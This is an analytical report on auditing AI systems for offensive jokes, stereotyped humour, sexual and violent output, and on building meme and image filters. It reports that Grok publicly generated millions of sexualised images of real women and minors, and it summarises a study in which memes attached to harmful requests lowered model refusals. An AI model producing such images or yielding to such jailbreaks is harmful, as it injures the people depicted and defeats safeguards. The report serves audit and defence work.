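### Telling, explaining and endorsing a joke

A model tells an offensive joke when it writes or completes one, explains it when it states what the joke leaves unsaid, and endorses it when it presents the joke's assumption as true. The example in the table is a user who uploads a meme of a couple lost in a forest. The scores are invented, but a scorer that responds mainly to vocabulary could plausibly produce them.

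| What the model does | Reply | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the joke | "Only an idiot asks a man for directions." | 0.74 |
| Explains it | "The joke assumes that men never admit to being lost, so only an idiot would ask one for directions." | 0.55 |
| Endorses it | "So true. Men would rather drive in circles all night than admit they're lost." | 0.14 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the scorer flags the joke and the explanation but not the endorsement. The explanation is neutral but repeats the word "idiot", while the endorsement presents a stereotype as fact without using any rude words.

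Auditors could score each reply again after removing the words it shares with the meme. If the explanation's score drops from 0.55 to 0.08, the meme's vocabulary caused the high score. But a reply that repeats an insult approvingly would also score lower, so a person or a judge model still has to record how the reply treats the joke. Some replies both explain the joke accurately and endorse it, for example by ending with "and it's funny because it's true".

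Judge models can also mislabel neutral text as toxic. In *Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 82% of serious headlines toxic, presumably because their subjects were unpleasant rather than because the text was hostile.

### Asking for a funnier picture

In *Humor as a window into generative AI bias*, Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025) tested how humour changes the people in generated images. According to PsyPost's *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases*, two research assistants who did not know the hypothesis gave ChatGPT 150 descriptions of human activities. ChatGPT turned these into detailed prompts, which the image generator DALL-E used to make images. The assistants then asked for a "funnier" version of each image. They ran the whole procedure twice, producing 600 images.

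The researchers coded the race, gender, age, body weight and visual impairment of the people shown. Old people, heavy people and people with visual impairments appeared more often in the funnier images, while racial and gender minorities appeared less often. The study was prompted by an earlier case in which ChatGPT, when asked for a funnier image, turned a white man driving a car into an obese man with oversized glasses.

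Saumure suggests that developers have overcorrected for bias about race and gender and done too little about weight, age and eyesight. This fits the results, but it is not clear that the minorities benefited, since leaving them out of funny pictures spares them ridicule but also makes them less visible.

The comparison also depends on who appeared in the original pictures. Only 9.8% showed women, and none showed heavy people. The share of heavy people therefore could not fall, so anyone who repeats the test should also request a change unrelated to humour, such as "more colourful". If heavy people appear in those pictures as well, humour is probably not the cause.

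The shift came mainly from DALL-E rather than from the prompts ChatGPT wrote for it, so a filter that checked only the prompts would have missed most of it. The study covered one system, and OpenAI has since released newer image generators.

### Stereotypes in the punchline

Dogra and colleagues examined the link between humour and harm in six open language models. They took 10,000 openings from Reddit jokes in which only the punchline contained a stereotype, and each model wrote five new punchlines per opening. A scorer trained on Reddit upvotes then estimated how funny each joke was, and a language model rated how stereotypical and how toxic it was. Because the six models are text models, the results do not show how a picture would change the jokes.

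Across all models, the mean humour score rose from 0.834 for jokes without a stereotype to 0.891 for strongly stereotypical ones, and from 0.844 for non-toxic jokes to 0.900 for severely toxic ones. Both increases are about 7%. The study's abstract gives a range of 10% to 21%, which matches the largest increases for individual models.

Dogra and colleagues argue that the stereotype itself raises the score, because the models completed each opening several times. But their comparison used only the highest-scoring of the five punchlines for each opening, so it mostly compares jokes with different openings. Some openings may make both good jokes and stereotypes more likely. A stronger test would compare stereotypical and other punchlines for the same opening.

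A language model also sorted the jokes into "not funny", "amusing" and "hilarious". It rated 81% of the strongly stereotypical jokes hilarious, compared with 69% of those without a stereotype. Funniness correlated only weakly with stereotypes (0.10) and toxicity (0.21). The toxicity ratings are uncertain, since a classifier labelled 71% of the jokes toxic and the language model only 35%.

Human judgements would be more convincing. Dogra and colleagues used some human judgements from an earlier study, in which people rated satirical headlines written by three models. The table gives the number of stereotypical headlines in each group, calculated from the published percentages.

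| Model | Stereotypical among funny headlines | Stereotypical among the others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9 of 44 (20%) | 6 of 38 (16%) |
| GPT-4 | 8 of 39 (21%) | 5 of 55 (9%) |
| Mistral-Instruct | 8 of 34 (24%) | 10 of 65 (15%) |
| All three | 25 of 117 (21%) | 21 of 158 (13%) |

Stereotypes were more common in the headlines that people found funny, but chance alone would produce an overall gap at least this large roughly one time in ten. The judge model labelled 85% of the funny headlines toxic and 84% of the others. The evidence that harmful jokes seem funnier is therefore stronger for automatic judges than for people.

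### Missed irony and hostility mistaken for play

Erol and colleagues called one of their five themes "misinterpretation and humour", but none of the topic labels in that theme refers to a misunderstanding. BERTopic groups the replies without the memes, so it can't distinguish a misreading from a sensible reply. For example, "This meme celebrates a happy family" is a sensible reply unless the meme mocks the family.

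A model that takes a meme's irony literally may flag a campaigner who mocks a prejudice as if she shared it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of hate detection in memes, cites earlier work that found this error to be common. Models may also mistake hostility for play and pass a hateful meme as harmless fun. Ma and colleagues saw this when models described hateful memes as playful or satirical.

In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) asked eight VLMs whether memes contained irony, metaphor, exaggeration or other figurative meaning. All eight tended to find such meaning where there was none. This tendency could lead to the second error, because a model might explain away a plain threat as exaggeration.

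This is compatible with the finding that models miss irony, because Zhou and colleagues named and defined each kind of figurative meaning in the prompt, which may have encouraged the models to find it. A model that receives a meme without these definitions may still read it literally. People also find the distinction difficult. Annotators of one of the collections, which contains political memes from 4chan, had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.42.

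A correct label does not prove that a model understood the joke. When two people checked the models' explanations for 90 memes, they found invented visual details and excessive interpretation even when the label was right. Auditors who use yes-or-no questions will therefore overestimate the models' understanding.

To recognise some memes as harmful, a viewer has to know what a symbol means. *They Said Memes Were Harmless — We Found the Ones That Hurt* (Tripathi, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Pepe the Frog with the caption "Welcome to our neighborhood", which looks friendly to anyone who does not know that the far right adopted the frog as a symbol. Another example is a picture of a dog with the words "Send them back", which a model could take for a joke about pets.

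Tripathi and colleagues tested eight open VLMs with about 7 billion parameters each. Without help, the models recognised sarcasm little better than guessing, with F1 scores of 51% to 57%. The researchers then built a system that looks up the people, objects and phrases in a meme in three databases, including one of hate speech terms. They also trained the models on groups of three memes. For a meme z, a second meme z⁺ has the same label (abusive or harmless), and a third, z⁻, has the opposite label but similar cultural references. The training reduces

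loss = max(0, 0.2 + d(z, z⁺) − d(z, z⁻)),

where d is the cosine distance between embeddings. If z is 0.5 from the meme with the same label and 0.4 from the one with the opposite label, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero once the meme with the opposite label is at least 0.2 farther away than the other. The model thus learns to separate satire from abuse when both use the same symbols.

With the full system, the F1 scores for sarcasm rose to between 65% and 71%. Each part's contribution is less clear, because the study's tables give different scores for the same full system (72.5% and 61.0% for LLaVA). In both tables, removing the database lookups lowered overall performance the most. For sarcasm, however, removing the training on groups of three lowered performance more, so training on similar memes with opposite meanings evidently helps more with sarcasm than looking up what a symbol stands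 for.

The lookups could also cause new errors. Many people use Pepe the Frog without political intent, and a system that links the frog to the far right may treat their jokes as propaganda. One published explanation labels a historical photograph with a swastika watermark as hateful propaganda, and a history teacher's slide might be labelled the same way.

A meme can affect a model's answer even when the user doesn't ask about the joke. When Lee and colleagues added memes to harmful requests, models refused less often and gave harmful answers more often. On average, the memes had a larger effect than computer-generated images or pictures of harmful text.

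This does not prove that humour weakened the models' safeguards, because the researchers wrote the requests to suit the memes but drew the other images at random from similar categories. Zhou and colleagues erased the text from memes and repaired the picture underneath, a technique that could help test the role of humour. If such a picture had the same effect on responses to harmful requests as the complete meme, the joke would not be the cause.

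### Training data or selection

Models may write harmful jokes because many jokes in their training data rely on stereotypes. The other likely cause is that developers or users keep the jokes that readers or automatic judges find funniest.

The training data explanation has some direct support. On average, about 55% of the punchlines that Dogra and colleagues collected were stereotypical before anyone picked out the funniest. Telling the models to avoid being offensive helped only partly. It cut the share of stereotypical jokes from 61% to 52% for one OLMo model and from 61% to 44% for a Mistral model, but lowered toxicity by only one or two percentage points. Every opening came from a joke with a stereotypical punchline, so these rates do not apply to jokes in general. The models may also have learned some of the original jokes.

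Dogra and colleagues also measured how predictable the punchlines were to the models. For a punchline with n tokens, the surprisal is

S = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | opening, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

Lower surprisal means that the model assigned the words a higher probability. In the three OLMo models, surprisal fell from 2.83 for punchlines without a stereotype to 2.76 for strongly stereotypical ones, so the typical probability of a token (e⁻ˢ) rose from 5.9% to 6.3%. In the other three models, surprisal rose from 2.65 to 2.75, so the probability fell from 7.1% to 6.4%. If stereotypes were simply the most familiar way to end a joke, surprisal should have fallen in all six models.

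Saumure's results also point towards training data, since asking for humour was enough to produce more images of old and heavy people, without anyone selecting the funniest ones. The developers' adjustments may explain why racial and gender minorities appeared less often instead.

Selection could make a small problem large. If a share s of a model's jokes is stereotypical, and each of these is w times as likely to be selected as any other joke, the share among the selected jokes is

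s′ = ws / (ws + 1 − s).

With s = 5% and w = 1.5, the share rises to 7.3%. If a developer trains the next model on the selected jokes and it reproduces their mix, the share can rise again with another round of selection. After ten rounds it would be about 75%. Dogra and colleagues warn of a similar loop, in which models write harmful jokes and automatic judges reward them. Their humour scorer could plausibly contribute to this loop, because it was trained on upvotes and may have picked up Reddit users' taste for stereotypes. They did not test the loop, since they did not train a new model on the selected jokes.

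Developers can add a second judge to check for harm. *From Perception to Punchline* (2025), which describes a VLM trained to write memes, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to filter out hate speech and sensitive content, but warns that adversarial prompts could bypass this filter. A politely worded stereotype might also pass the filter and then rank highly for funniness.

The evidence for training data is stronger so far, though both causes could contribute, with training data setting the initial share of harmful jokes and selection raising it. An experiment could measure the effect of selection by training two copies of a model on its own jokes, one on a random sample and the other on those a humour scorer rated highest. If the second copy then wrote more stereotypical jokes, selection would be responsible for the difference.

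## Sexual, profane and violent material

The meme audit grouped crude and sexual replies under one theme, "offensive and explicit content", although a joke can be crude without being sexual. People use "explicit" for swearing, sexual text, sexual images of invented people, sexual images of real people who have not consented, and gore (graphic pictures of injury or death). If an auditor reports a single rate for all of these, a mild swear word in a caption counts as much as a fake nude photograph of a real person.

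### What "explicit" covers

The table covers adults only, because the law treats sexual material involving children separately.

| Kind | Who may be harmed | Usual legal position | What a detector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | Readers who dislike it | Legal | The words |
| Sexual text about invented people | Readers who did not want it, especially children | Legal for adults in most Western countries | The meaning of the text |
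| Sexual images of invented people | Viewers who did not want them, especially children | Legal for adults in most Western countries | The picture |
| Sexual images of real people without consent | The person shown | Illegal in a growing number of countries | The picture, the person's identity and evidence about consent |
| Gore | Viewers, and relatives if the victim is real | Mostly legal | The picture and often its source |

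Swearing is the easiest of the three to detect, since a list of words catches most of it, and it is usually the least harmful. The same list would miss a sexual story written in euphemisms. Gore is easy to recognise, but it is hard to judge whether it is harmful, because a picture of bodies in a bombed street could be evidence of a war crime, a still from a film, or something a bully sends to a victim's family.

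A sexual picture of an invented adult mainly affects the people who see it, but a realistic one of a real teacher can get her fired, even if a pupil shares it with only ten people and deletes it the next day. A nudity detector may rate the two pictures as equally explicit.

The law on sexual images of real adults has changed quickly. Until its new ban, the EU dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) only indirectly, through privacy and transparency rules (Euronews, 2026). The US and the UK now require platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, *Targeted and Ignored*, 2026), but this helps only after someone has found the image.

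### The mixed theme in the meme audit

Erol and colleagues describe their explicit theme as derogatory language, profanity and sexual remarks, and the topic words fit that description. The topic labelled "Explicit and Offensive Content" includes a swear word and anatomical and sexual terms. "Offensive and Vulgar Language" includes swearing, a childish word for urinating, and the words "momma", "couple" and "pool". The topic about low intelligence, whose words include "diaper", seems to consist of non-sexual insults.

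Sexual and violent words also occur outside the explicit theme. Of the eight example topics the researchers print from the other four themes, six contain a sexual, violent or profane word. One political topic includes a word for sexual touching, and one racism topic includes a word for sexual assault. Because each topic has only one theme, the explicit theme's share of the topics (10%) is a poor measure of how much of the toxic output was sexual.

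The audit may have entirely missed sexual text that contains no insults or swearing. None of the six Perspective API attributes it used measures sexual content directly, and profanity is the closest. If a model answered a meme with a politely worded sexual story about the person in it, the reply might have scored too low for anyone to read it.

### Unsafe images from open generators

*Unsafe Diffusion*, the 2023 study that derived its categories from clusters of pictures, provides an early measurement for images. Qu and colleagues tested four open generators: Stable Diffusion, Latent Diffusion, DALL·E mini and an open imitation of DALL·E 2. The prompts came from 4chan, Lexica and a set built from templates, with harmless captions of everyday scenes for comparison. The researchers trained a classifier, which labelled 14.56% of all the images unsafe. Stable Diffusion had the highest rate, 18.92%.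 If each generator made the same number of images, the other three averaged about 13.1%.

The 14.56% unsafe rate includes hateful and political images as well as explicit ones. It also combines results from hostile and harmless prompts. If a third of the images came from the harmless prompts and none of those was unsafe, the rate for the hostile prompts would be 21.8%.

Qu and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, and estimate that 3.46% to 5.80% of it was unsafe, depending on the generator. This is plausible, since a generator trained on few sexual or bloody pictures should be worse at making them. But the prompts also mattered, since the same generators, trained on the same data, produced more unsafe images from the template prompts than from any other set.

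In OpenAI's more recent tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5, one of the two models had an unsafe rate of 1.09%. The difference from the earlier 14.56% does not measure progress, because OpenAI tested a finished product with several layers of checks, used its own policy and prompts, and counted prompts rather than images. Open generators that people run at home without any checks could still have much higher rates.

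### Grok and the photographs of real people

Tests with hostile prompts also cannot show how many people will make such requests once a product is available. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter pictures. On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent. Two days later, Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Huge numbers of users then asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

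Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, published in The New York Times, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

To estimate the number of sexual images, the reporters used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether these were sexual, then checked a selection by eye. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample from a total that Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts at 4.6 million images. It counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with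 millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted 12,995 of 20,000 images as sexualised, using AI to assist the analysis. For a third count, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), the European nonprofit AI Forensics looked for people in "minimal attire".

| Count | Dates of the sample | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
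| Conger and colleagues | January 1–7 | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million |
| CCDH | December 29 – January 8 | 20,000 | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65% | 3.0 million |
| AI Forensics | December 25 – January 1 | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |

The gap between the Times's 41% and CCDH's 65% is too large to be due to chance, because CCDH's random sample of 20,000 gives a margin of error of only about 0.7 percentage points. Part of the gap exists because the Times counted only women. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If the same was true of the CCDH images, about 53% of its sample would be sexualised images of women, which would account for half of the gap. The rest probably comes from differences in what each count considered sexualised. The Times called its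 estimate conservative, while CCDH included ordinary swimwear.

The 81% also implies that about 43% of the pictures in the AI Forensics sample showed women in minimal attire. This is close to the Times's figure, but the similarity may be a coincidence, because most of the sample predates the surge.

The Times compares the surge with Mr. Deepfakes, a website that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced far more pictures within days, but many showed people in bikinis, so the two totals cover material of different severity.

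### Children and consent in the counts

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, or 0.5%, and extrapolated this to more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material appeared, which treats the middle of that range as a minimum. It also counts every sexualised image as abuse material, though a picture of a child in swimwear can meet CCDH's definition but not the narrower legal one.

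AI Forensics reports that 2% of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times the CCDH share, but it includes young people regardless of what they wore, and it counts 18-year-olds, who are adults. Google's Gemini estimated the ages, and if it misclassified 1% of the older people as 18 or younger, about half of the 2% would be errors.

None of these counts measured consent. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that CCDH did not assess whether people had agreed to the edits. Yet an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) calls all three million images non-consensual. Some users may have altered pictures of themselves, as Musk did, and some images may show invented people.

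Requests are better evidence about consent than finished pictures. The Guardian described a Trinity College Dublin doctoral researcher's analysis of roughly 500 posts. Nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Some users replied to a woman's own self-portrait with the request, so it is fairly clear that the picture was not theirs. But Grok may not have fulfilled every request, so this share cannot be applied to the images it produced.

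The public posts were probably not the most explicit material either. X limited image creation to paying users on about January 8 and announced further restrictions on January 14. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of pictures showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by January 13–14. Better safeguards may explain the drop, but so may the loss of non-paying users. People could still generate images of full nudity and sexual acts on Grok's website and app. An auditor who monitored only Grok's account on X would have seen the decline but missed these more explicit images.

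In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that sexualised deepfakes were still on the platform. Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations in January, and the British regulator Ofcom (2026) published an update on its investigation in October.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

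Nudification apps alter photographs to make the people in them appear naked. Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned these apps and other AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, companies may not put such systems on the EU market, and nobody may put them into service or use them in the EU. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

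The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits providers from offering systems intended to depict identifiable people's intimate parts, or to depict them in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. It covers realistic images, video and sound. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. The ban also applies if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of a system that lacks adequate safeguards. General image generators can therefore fall under the ban even if their developers did not intend this use.

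The table applies the rules to six pictures that a system might make.

| Picture | Covered by the ban? | Can an auditor tell from the picture alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic nude made from a photograph of the mayor, without her consent | Yes | No |
| The same picture, with her explicit consent | No | No |
| A realistic nude of an invented woman | No | No, she might be real |
| The mayor in a bikini, without her consent and with no intimate parts exposed | No | Yes |
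| A cartoon nude of the mayor with impossible proportions | No | Yes |
| An existing nude photograph with a brighter background | No | No, the original is needed |

The two nudes of the mayor could be identical, so to tell them apart an auditor has to find out who is in the picture and whether she consented. The audit therefore has to keep the uploaded photograph and examine how the system obtains consent. A checkbox labelled "I have permission" records only the uploader's claim. Under the regulation, systems intended for intimate images should collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

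Auditors can safely test whether an app will undress people without their consent by using photographs of adult volunteers who have agreed in writing to the specific edits. If the app undresses a volunteer without asking for evidence that she agreed, it would presumably do the same to someone who had not. Photographs of invented people would be a poorer test, because a system might have safeguards that respond only to well-known faces.

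Auditors also have to repeat their attempts, because the rules concern reproducible outcomes. If safeguards fail in 1% of attempts, a single test will almost certainly find nothing, but someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one prohibited picture. The regulation's test is whether safeguards match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such material, and it sets no maximum failure rate. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027.

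The ban would not have covered many of the images in the Grok counts, because a bikini usually hides the intimate parts that the rules list. Such pictures can still humiliate people and may break other laws. A count of "sexualised images" will therefore overstate violations of the ban, but counting only violations will miss much of what women complained about in January.

### Searching by name

Shultz and colleagues started their audit with names instead of pictures, searching 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found such material linked to 50 members. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six of the women in parliament.

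Only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images on a live page. The search found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool next to the politician's biography or portrait. In other cases, the search engine still listed a page that had disappeared or might never have contained an image. The one-in-six figure therefore measures exposure to this trade rather than the number of women with deepfakes online. A search by name also misses unlabelled pictures, so the true number with deepfakes could be higher than eight.

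Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after its ban on AI nudification began to apply, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The European Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading through their app stores, search engine and social networks.

### Testing for child abuse material

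The EU's separate ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material applies regardless of identity or consent. INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, notes in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that such material can be wholly synthetic, not based on a photograph of a real child. A sexual image of an invented child can be illegal, even though the rules on intimate images don't cover a nude of an invented adult.

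This makes auditing difficult because a successful test could itself produce illegal material. The EU regulation allows for testing whether a system complies with the ban, but only where national law provides a "without right" defence, meaning that it recognises the activity as legitimate. A test that is lawful in one country could therefore be a crime in another, so auditors need legal authority before they begin, whatever their intentions.

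Auditors can avoid creating the material by testing the parts of a system separately. A developer can disconnect the image generator, send prohibited requests to the component that screens prompts, and record how many it blocks. The developer can also test the output check's age estimates on ordinary pictures of clothed people and its nudity detection on lawful pictures of adults. Comparing training images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material finds copies without anyone having to look at the pictures, but it misses new images.

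Testing the prompt check and the output check separately gives only indirect evidence about the whole system. Suppose the prompt check misses 2% of prohibited requests and the output check misses 5% of prohibited images. If the errors are independent, 0.1% of prohibited requests get past both. But both checks may fail on the same cases, such as those involving people whose age is unclear. If the output check misses half of the images produced by the missed requests, 1% of prohibited requests get past both.

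Outside auditors usually cannot shut down an image generator, and they may come across suspected child sexual abuse material while studying something else. Keeping a copy can be a crime in most countries, so they should report the material rather than add it to a dataset. In January, AI Forensics found sexual pictures of people who might be minors and reported them to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French reporting service.

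## How audit findings become a content filter

Erol and colleagues recommend safeguards that take context into account and suit the individual model, but they did not build or test a filter. Two of the researchers also worked on the detector in *Just KIDDIN’* by Garg, Padhi and colleagues, which classifies memes rather than models' replies to them. Other researchers have documented how they turned harm categories into working filters, mostly for images.

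### Writing the rule

The audit category "ridicule of politicians" is too broad to use as a filter rule, because it covers threats as well as jokes. A city newspaper that allows mockery of officials' work but forbids stereotypes about mothers needs a rule with examples of what to block and what to allow.

| Caption for the meme about the half-built bridge | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Only a clown throws a party for half a bridge." | Allow | Mocks what the mayor did in office |
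| "The meme mocks the mayor for opening half a bridge." | Allow | Explains the joke |
| "With three children at home, she was never going to finish a bridge." | Block | Stereotype about mothers |
| "No bridge could carry a mayor that fat." | Block | Abuse about her body |
| "Somebody should push her off the end of it." | Block | Encourages violence |
| "The builder paid her to leave it unfinished." | Ask an editor | Needs evidence |

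Using another dataset's guidelines can reverse these decisions. The guidelines Pan and colleagues wrote for MultiOFF, another collection of political memes, also list ridicule of public figures as offensive, so a filter that used them would probably block the clown caption.

Without a written rule, a model classifies content by its own definition of harm. *UnsafeBench* (Qu et al.) used GPT-4V, an early OpenAI VLM, to sort images into safe and unsafe. GPT-4V's F1 score was 0.61 with no definitions in the prompt, 0.68 with a definition of the category, and 0.71 when the prompt also told the model to forget its own definition.

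### Labelling the examples

The 3,287 flagged replies from the meme audit are an obvious source of examples, but the newspaper would allow some of them, such as the clown caption. Labelling every flagged reply "block" would train the filter to remove those too. The flagged replies also include nothing like the remark about the mother of three, which the scorer did not flag. Auditors therefore have to add low-scoring replies and label the whole set again under the new rule, looking at each reply alongside its meme.

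Poppi and colleagues measured how many wrong labels this kind of shortcut can cause. To build the training data for *ShieldCLIP*, they had a language model rewrite harmless captions around harmful concepts and an image generator make a picture from each new caption. Earlier work had labelled all the results unsafe, but a caption about fraud may lead to a picture of an ordinary office, and a harmless caption about an operating room may lead to a disturbing one. When they labelled captions and pictures separately, they found four kinds of pairs.

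| Caption | Picture | Share of generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% |
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% |

Treating all the generated data as harmful would therefore have mislabelled the caption, the picture or both in 47.7% of the pairs. Of the captions, 17.2% were safe, as were 39.3% of the pictures, so about 28% of all items would have had the wrong label. These figures are approximate because classifiers assigned the labels. In a check of 1,000 pairs, people agreed with 86% of the caption labels and 81% of the picture labels.

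Poppi and colleagues used the data to retrain part of an image generator and tested it with I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. With separate labels, 3.5% of the pictures were harmful, compared with 6.7% when the researchers labelled all the generated data unsafe.

### Adding harmless lookalikes

A filter trained on sexist captions about mayors and harmless captions about beaches may block captions about mayors whether or not they are sexist. It also needs harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones, such as "The mayor brought her three children to see the bridge."

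Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldVLM*, trained a guard model to detect implicit toxicity. They built 2,100 pairs of text and image that are each harmless alone but harmful together. For most of them, GPT-4o invented a harmful scenario and split it into a harmless text and a harmless image description, and an image generator made the picture. People then checked and revised the pairs. The researchers distinguish five ways in which the harm can arise:

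- A word changes its meaning next to the image, as when "odd clothing" turns out to refer to ethnic dress.
- The setting makes an action offensive, such as telling jokes among mourners.
- A symbol stands for something else, such as a clown that expresses contempt.
- The combination suggests an intention, as when "follow someone" accompanies a shadowy figure.
- The viewer needs cultural knowledge, for example that chrysanthemums are for mourning in some countries and would be an insult at a wedding.

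The training set had equal numbers of unsafe and safe examples, 2,119 of each, so a model could not do well by always giving the same answer. But the safe examples did not closely resemble the unsafe ones. For statements like those on social media, the safe examples came from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, while all but 33 of the 1,050 unsafe statements had newly generated pictures. The model could therefore have learned, in part, to tell photographs from synthetic images.

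One of the study's own experiments fits this suspicion. When Cui and colleagues trained the model to give only a verdict, without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy on implicit toxicity hardly changed (84.2% instead of 85.0%), but its accuracy on explicitly toxic material from other sources fell from 89.2% to 83.7%. The researchers suspect the model had picked up superficial patterns. Pairs that share a picture and differ only in the text would prevent this particular shortcut. The clown caption and the remark about the mother would make such a pair, since both belong to the same meme.

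*UnsafeBench* used a different kind of lookalike for its filter, PerspectiveVision, which receives an image and a list of forbidden categories. Qu and colleagues took unsafe images, replaced the list with categories that did not apply, and changed the correct answer to "safe". For example, a picture of a hate symbol is acceptable under a policy that forbids only spam. Similarly, the clown caption could appear twice in a training set, once with the newspaper's policy and the answer "allow", and once with a school's ban on insults and the answer "block".

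### Training the classifier

*Unsafe Diffusion* (2023) describes an early detector built from discovered categories. Qu and colleagues derived five categories of unsafe images from clusters, then labelled 800 generated images and used 60% of them for training. They turned each image into an embedding with CLIP, a widely used encoder for images and text. They left CLIP unchanged and trained a small network for each category to predict whether an image belonged to it. The table compares the detector with three others on the remaining 40%, using only the labels safe and unsafe.

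| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's built-in filter | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Q16, an existing detector | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Q16 after training on the new labels | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| The new detector | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Precision is the share of flagged images that were unsafe, and recall is another name for sensitivity. Most of the improvement came from the labelled images rather than the five categories. Q16 only classifies images as safe or unsafe, and training it on the new labels raised its F1 from 0.59 to 0.80. With about 320 test images, the remaining difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

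The detector had few examples of the rarer harms. Only 35 of the 800 images were hateful, so about 21 were available for training. When the researchers tested the detector on hateful memes they had generated for another experiment, it flagged 44.19% of them, which corresponds to 19 of 43.

*UnsafeBench* later tested this detector and seven other classifiers on 10,146 real and generated images. The table gives F1 scores for some of the classifiers, and a dash means the classifier does not cover that category.

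| Classifier | Sexual | Political | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector from *Unsafe Diffusion* | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Q16 | – | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| LLaVA | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4V | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

The political scores are worse than they look, because annotators labelled 487 of the 831 political images unsafe, and a filter that blocked all 831 would have an F1 of 0.74. Only GPT-4V scored higher, and only slightly. A filter of this kind might well block a cartoon of the mayor with the clown caption just because it shows a politician.

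The detector from *Unsafe Diffusion* had an F1 of 0.74 for political content on generated images but 0.21 on real ones, probably in part because it was trained only on generated images. Classifiers trained on real photographs often missed nudity in generated pictures that looked like paintings or combined several small images in a grid.

Qu and colleagues built PerspectiveVision to correct these weaknesses by training LLaVA on 80% of their images. On the other 20%, its F1 was 0.84, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4V and 0.86 for a simpler filter that adds a small classifier to CLIP for each category. But on five image collections from other sources, the simpler filter averaged 0.70 and PerspectiveVision 0.81. (These are plain averages of the five published scores. The study's own averages are higher, at 0.75 and 0.84.) A filter's score on images from its own dataset therefore doesn't reliably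 predict its score on other images.

Unlike these image classifiers, ShieldVLM takes a meme and a reply together, as the newspaper's rule requires. Half of its test examples were safe, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

| Filter | Statements | Prompts | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 55.7% | 65.7% | 51.2% |
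| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 87.5% | 56.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 89.0% | 66.5% |
| ShieldVLM | 89.1% | 91.2% | 74.8% |

The clown caption belongs in the last column, because a filter would have to judge the meme, the user's request and the model's reply together. Judging all three together was the hardest task for every model except OpenAI's service, which did no better than guessing on any task. The general models tested are old, and newer ones may do much better. Training ShieldVLM took about an hour and a half on four processors, so the labelled examples for a filter like this probably cost more than the computing.

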